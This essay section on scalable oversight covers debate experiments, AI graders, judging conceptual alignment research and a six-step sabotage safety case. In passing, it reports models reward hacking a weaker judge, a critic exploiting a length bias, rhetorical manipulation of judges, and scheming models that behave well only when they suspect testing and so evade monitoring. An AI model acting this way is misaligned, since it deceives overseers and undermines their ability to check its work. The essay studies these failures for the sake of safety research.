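*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler method with stronger guarantees. Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one part to examine. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, but no more than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support her, and if Bob checks ten of them at random, he has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that doesn't. If she claims that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority and Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules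 don't allow that argument.

Li and colleagues also proved that any method that treats human judgment as a black box, using only the human's answers and not how the human reached them, needs at least roughly as many steps as theirs. All these theorems still assume that the human answers the last small question correctly.

### What happens when people judge debates

The first experiments tested whether debates helped people answer questions about a story. Short debates didn't help in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. In the best-known of these studies, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. But debaters who can quote from a hidden text are partly supplying missing evidence. Later studies found smaller gains or none when judges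 could see everything the debaters saw, which is closer to the situation of a referee with a difficult proof.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a related question, in three short turns each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

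The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Judging from the percentages, only about 92 people took part in the basic debate condition, so chance alone could explain the difference between 57.6 and 50. Chance could also explain the nine-point difference between the debate group and the single-adviser group afterwards. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose to 75 percent, but this excluded nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

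Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. Very weak judges may do better when the two advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lowered it by about 3 points for stronger ones.

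### As the gap between judge and AI grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested AI judges of different abilities against AI debaters of different abilities. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that skill at judging debates needn't fall behind skill at arguing.

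They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next, and so on. The chain works only if every link holds, and five links that each hold 90 percent of the time all hold only 59 percent of the time. With debate, the best chain had a 51.7 percent chance of successfully overseeing a system rated 400 points above the trusted model, and the chance fell further for stronger systems. In chess, a player with a 400-point rating advantage can expect to score about 91 percent. The ratings here come from Chatbot Arena and partly reflect what people like, so these numbers are a rough guide at best.

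Developers care most about whether debate still works when they train on its results, since training gives the AI system many chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on hard competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged a stronger one without seeing the correct answers. When the stronger model submitted solutions without debate, it soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

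When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the correct answers determined the reward. Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap, by the measure used in the weak-to-strong experiments. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then held up, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

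But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining some points properly. They think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict the debaters.

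### When help misleads the judge

People are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one side pressed an early impression, argued from a logical fallacy, used needless jargon or wrote more, while the facts stayed the same. On average, these rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

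Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which a trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect. They also gave the tricks to only one side, and the effects might cancel out if both debaters used them. However, training would reward whatever wins, and a debater with a weak case needs tricks more.

Help can also mislead when nobody is trying to deceive. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right more often than people were, but on the 280 sentences where it was least sure, people beat it by 71 percent to 61. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried the same division of labor on a wider mix of questions and gained almost nothing:

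| Who decides | Fact-checking | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| AI, with people deciding where it is unsure | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| The same, with AI-gathered evidence for the people | 91.3% | not tested |

In fact-checking, people made good use of search results and quotations, but when the assistant also showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, they trusted it too much and accepted its mistakes. Once people had practiced, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate.

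On the mixed questions, people could add little because the AI was wrong and people were right in only 8.9 percent of cases. Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance. The clearest benefit was therefore that people adopted the AI's correct answers, which does little to help them catch its mistakes.

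Human judges helped by AI do better in some routine work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than unaided reviewers or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Each check covers a specific legal requirement, which is much easier to confirm than a new scientific argument.

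### AI systems as graders

When there is too much work for people to judge, even with help, an AI system can do the grading. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on formulas in number theory that ran in July and August 2026, attracted 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of three AI graders with those of human experts on 137 answers to the contest's eight main questions. The possible verdicts on each proof were "correct", "partial" and "major issues".

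The AI graders agreed with the human verdict on 66 percent of the proofs. The organizers then had the graders first summarize the proof and the code separately and look for conflicts between them. With this procedure, the graders accepted fewer flawed proofs but rejected more correct ones, and agreement on proofs fell to 63 percent. Agreement on code rose from 54 to 63 percent, but a grader who marked every piece of code "partial" would also have reached 54 percent.

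These figures imply that about one in five of the proofs the graders accepted had a flaw, or about one in six with the structured procedure. The graders are reliable enough to decide which proofs an expert should read first, but not to accept proofs on their own. Stronger models than these three were available and might do considerably better.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that all three AI graders came from the Claude and GPT families, as did the models that the most successful contestants had used. The human verdicts weren't independent either. One person judged each part of a submission, after reading summaries by Claude and GPT models and with help from OpenAI's Codex. An error that these models all tend to miss could get past the contestant, the AI grader and the human expert's assistant, and then count as agreement between the grader and the expert.

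Shared errors matter most when an AI system has already checked its own work. Suppose an AI grader catches 90 percent of the errors in proofs written by people. If it then grades a proof by a copy of the same model, and that copy has already removed every error it could find, the remaining errors are mostly ones the model can't detect, so the grader will catch very few of them.

Adding more AI graders helps less than expected for the same reason. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single AI judge was right 89.55 percent of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time. If three judges that good made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 97 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues found that mixing models can help. They gave roughly half the AI judges on each panel a false belief and let them discuss a debate. Accuracy rose from 58 to 64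 percent on panels of seven that mixed models, but not on panels of copies of one model. On the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one.

Human graders still have an advantage, since their mistakes are less likely to match those of the AI author. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that people may not think to look for mistakes no human would make. In their example, an AI doing research tests whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

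### Teaching the judge

AI can also improve the judge's ability. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were unusual in human games and that another AI could learn from examples, then picked positions to illustrate each one.

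Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions based on the same ideas, and all four did better than before. Even people at the top of a field could therefore learn from a system that had surpassed them, without a written explanation.

The study was small and had no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. It counted an answer as correct when it matched the move AlphaZero preferred, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good. In a field without clear wins and losses, experts could learn an AI system's mistakes in the same way, and their growing agreement with it would look like progress. The study also excluded ideas that another AI system couldn't learn from examples, which may be the ones human judges would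 find hardest to assess.

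## Research that neither proof nor experiment can settle

A task is hard to check when no proof, test or timely outcome shows whether the result is right. Much of alignment research is hard to check, and so are philosophy, long-range policy and arguments that a new model is safe. Losing qualified judges would matter most in these areas, because neither a proof checker nor a laboratory could replace them.

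### How people evaluate different kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a clear measure, such as how well a model predicts internet text, so anyone can see whether the result improved.

Ordinary empirical science takes more judgment. Biologists have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but others can test the predictions that follow from their interpretation. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of evaluating such work, thanks to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. He thinks the record is weaker where experiments are difficult, as in economics.

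Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. They have to rely on their conclusions without first being able to check them against the answer. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, despite its new concepts, because astronomers could test its predictions. Work can stop being conceptual. When Irving and his coauthors proposed AI debate in 2018, people could do little more than argue about whether it would help human judges, but researchers have since run experiments on it.

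Alignment research includes all three kinds. Developers can measure how often a model cheats on a task and run experiments to find out why. But they also have to anticipate dangers they can't demonstrate in any current model, and judge whether their overall plan is sound. Carlsmith expects that safely building AI far beyond human ability will require more conceptual research.

### Why nothing decides the matter

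A proof can settle a conceptual question about alignment only after someone has stated the question precisely. Suppose a researcher defines deception as asserting something one believes to be false, then proves that a certain AI system never does it. The system could still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that judging whether a formal definition captures the right concern is now a main bottleneck in the field, because AI is rapidly taking over the technical work. Lean users also have to check that their formal statements capture what they mean, but mathematicians already agree on the definitions of basic concepts such as prime numbers.

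The decisive test of a safety argument is to use the model and see what happens, which is unacceptable if failure would be catastrophic. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can start it with pretend money, then give it a little real money, then more. Each test is riskier than the last but more informative, and the developer can afford most failures. Developers can't test alignment this way, because once a superhuman AI system with bad intentions had caused a disaster, it would be too late to correct its training. They can safely ask people whether the research looks good instead, but the answers may not show whether the system is safe.

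The outcome of a long-range policy may come decades too late to be useful. Even then, people see only the results of the policy they chose and have to guess how the alternatives would have turned out. A correct warning can also look false afterwards because people acted on it. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), suggests partly getting around the delay by grading shorter forecasts and testing safety arguments on less dangerous systems. This would show who reasons well about the next year, but it is weaker evidence of how well they reason about the next fifty years.

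Philosophy never gets this kind of feedback. Carlsmith's most worrying example is manipulation. Suppose an AI system knows that a person will approve a plan presented one way but reject the same plan presented another way. It can't find out which presentation is manipulative by asking the person, because the answer may also depend on how it words the question. Carlsmith thinks some such questions may have no answer that is correct for every reasoner, only one that people would endorse after enough reflection. If so, the ground truth is what people would think under conditions nobody can fully create.

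### Judging the work or the way AI produced it

People often trust work they can't evaluate directly because they know something about how it was made. Carlsmith's example is a textbook on string theory. A physicist can check it for mistakes, while anyone else can ask who wrote it and whether experts reviewed it. He calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most judgments mix the two.

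This distinction is a reason to doubt that people can judge an AI researcher's work as they judge a colleague's. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they have less evidence that an AI system is, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

Researchers can gather evidence about the process behind an AI system's work. They can study how the system behaves on problems whose answers they know, test how well that behavior carries over to harder problems, and examine its internal activity. But a system that was scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals, could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting scheming especially important once people can no longer judge the output.

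He has several reasons for hope. Like Leike, he thinks people will at first need to judge only research about as good as the best human experts' work. Companies also have a financial incentive to solve some of the same evaluation problems, because they want AI to design products and find cures for diseases. Above all, he thinks AI could do a huge amount of empirical alignment research and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure how many an AI-assisted judge finds.

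Carlsmith worries most about people's poor record of resolving conceptual disputes. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano, and couldn't work out who was right even though both were honest. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on AI systems "as good as the best experts", because such systems are hard to recognize when people disagree about who the best experts are. Carlsmith also doubts that splitting a question into smaller parts always helps. A large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however finely it was divided, and string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman work.

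Leike is more optimistic, although his team made little progress on this kind of task in 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, he points out that researchers can already measure progress on several parts of alignment, for example by the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. Where people can't evaluate an AI system's choice of what to study, the system could simply try many things and replicate the most interesting results. He adds that such choices take up only a small part of his team's time.

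One reader replied that research also requires judgment after the topic is chosen. An AI system that writes research code makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and checking them all is impractical. The point about checking is convincing, but many of these decisions probably don't affect the conclusion. Having a second AI system repeat the study with different code would reveal some of those that do, unless it made the same choices as the first.

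### What human approval cannot teach

Bowkis and colleagues apply these worries to a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on their successors' safety. The research has to produce what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. They argue that this assessment can go wrong even if none of the agents are scheming, because training on people's approval leaves the mistakes that people tend to miss, and those mistakes will end up in the assessment.

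In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. In this plan, the first serious mistake could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone noticed. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the agents must get these tasks right the first time, and that human approval alone can't train them to do so. They see two alternatives.

The first approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill generalizes. Suppose developers want an agent to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can score those predictions. But if the tests don't measure honesty, the agent becomes good at predicting the results of flawed tests. Developers can't measure whether the skill carried over, because they would have to judge the new experiments, which they can't do. An agent's success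 at writing is weak evidence that the skill will carry over, since people can usually recognize good writing.

To study the problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest either running sandwiching experiments or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. These experiments could show that a method fails, but if it succeeds, people still have to assume it will work on questions nobody has answered.

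The second alternative is better oversight, for instance by debate or by splitting a task into parts. Some parts will still require judgment. One part of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new model that nobody made misaligned on purpose, and specialists could reasonably disagree about that. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

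### A safety argument in six steps

Companies already have to make arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies on three main claims, about what to expect given experience with earlier models, what the company found when it tested this model, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. The table gives a simplified example with invented numbers, in which a company wants to use a new model in its own research and argues that the model is very unlikely to sabotage that research.

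| Step | How people can check it | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests ran as described | A software specialist reads the code and reruns it | Very little |
| 2. The model attempted no sabotage in 3,000 tests | Experiment | Whether the graders would recognize subtle sabotage |
| 3. Monitoring would catch most sabotage | Experiment: engineers plant 200 acts of sabotage, and monitoring catches 190 | Whether the model's own sabotage would resemble the planted acts |
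| 4. The model behaves the same way in real use | Partly by experiment: researchers make some tests more realistic and compare | Whether this holds in rare situations with high stakes |
| 5. Earlier models did no serious harm, and this one is similar | Records of earlier models | Whether the new model is similar enough |
| 6. Together, this evidence makes the risk low | No direct check | Nearly everything |

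Even the experimental steps establish less than they seem to. Finding no sabotage attempts in 3,000 tests still allows a true rate of about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the AI would attempt sabotage about 10,000 times in 10 million tasks. The company therefore needs the later steps, which are harder to check.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, shows how step 4 can fail. The company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let the model work more widely as an agent internally. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviors appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long-running tasks in so short a time.

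Mythos also weakened step 5. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because the new model was so much more capable. That seems right, but no experiment shows how much less weight that record should get. The argument from earlier models works best when each model is only slightly better than the last, and one commenter on the AI Security Institute note expects that pattern to continue.

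Real use can provide some safe feedback, because not every failure is a disaster. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Bowkis and colleagues' claim that alignment lacks safe feedback is therefore too strong for present models. But the incidents provide less evidence about a model that could avoid detection until it could do serious harm.

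Different specialists can check different steps, but someone still has to judge step 6. Another commenter on the note compares this person to US Army officers in the 1940s, who had to take physicists' word that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists could at least do a calculation, whereas there is no agreed method of calculation for step 6.

Few people are in a position to judge these arguments, because doing so takes both skill and access that Anthropic controls. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent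 evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, because the company can't publish everything that bears on safety.

Outside reviewers can disagree with a company even when it gives them extensive access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

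In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about such risks are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests don't settle much either, because it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on them. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. More people could then judge the evidence, and it would be easier to tell which investigators are competent.

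### How small and shared errors add up

Step 6 can go badly wrong even if every earlier step is nearly right. Suppose a company starts out thinking a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Ten studies then each report a result that the company takes to be twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If the correct figure for each study is 1.5 instead of 2, the odds should be only about 58 to 1. Reviewers could easily overlook the difference in any one study, but together the ten errors make the odds of danger look almost 18 times smaller than they are.

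Shared errors can do more damage. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the company has three ways to check: behavioral tests, inspection of the model's internal activity, and monitoring. Each misses a dangerous model 10 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the misses are independent, all three miss a dangerous model one time in 1,000. A model that passes all three then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being dangerous.

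Now suppose that all three methods depend on the model not realizing that someone is watching it, and that this assumption fails for 5 percent of dangerous models. The chance that all three methods miss a dangerous model is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = s + (1-s)\,p^3$$

where *s* is the chance that the shared assumption fails and *p* is the chance that each method misses a dangerous model when it holds. For each method to still miss 10 percent overall, *p* must be about 5.3 percent. All three then miss about 5 percent of dangerous models, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to about 1 in 81. Each method is exactly as reliable as before, so a reviewer who assessed them one at a time would find no difference.

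Comparing the methods in pairs may not reveal the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two coins and also records whether they match, any two of the three results are unrelated, but any two determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

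A company could base its assessment on a few key studies, which would leave fewer dependencies to find. But if an AI agent chose the studies, the company would have to trust the agent's judgment about which ones mattered. Engineers who assess other dangerous technologies sometimes map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think doing the same could help here. But the map can include only the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

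### Criticism and slow agreement

People have made progress on conceptual questions without experiments, by criticizing one another's arguments. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified, true belief about the time, but most people wouldn't call this knowledge. Philosophers soon accepted that the definition was inadequate. They still haven't agreed on a replacement, which suggests that criticism is better at exposing wrong answers than at establishing right ones.

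Agreement doesn't prove that a claim is true either. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Carlsmith notes that in philosophy, people can observe that a consensus has formed, but this doesn't show that the consensus is right.

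If most researchers relied on the same few AI models for arguments and objections, their agreement could become even weaker evidence. But AI models used as critics could help by finding objections that people would have taken years to notice, provided these models didn't share the errors of the systems that produced the work.

Criticism also takes time. METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after the date Anthropic's assessment covered, and by then the company had moved on to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes science and technology are beginning to advance faster than people can make sense of them. One of his examples is a mathematical proof that Lean had accepted. People could rely on the theorem before they understood it, but nobody can rely on a safety argument in that way.

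Companies can give critics more time by slowing down. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in 2026 to work on safety. A delay of a few months would be enough for a review like METR's, but probably not for the philosophical questions. Some of these belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which Carlsmith thinks could matter when AI systems negotiate. In its best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a person must decide whether to take one box or two from someone who has almost certainly predicted the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and in a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 39 percent favored two boxes and 31 percent favored one.
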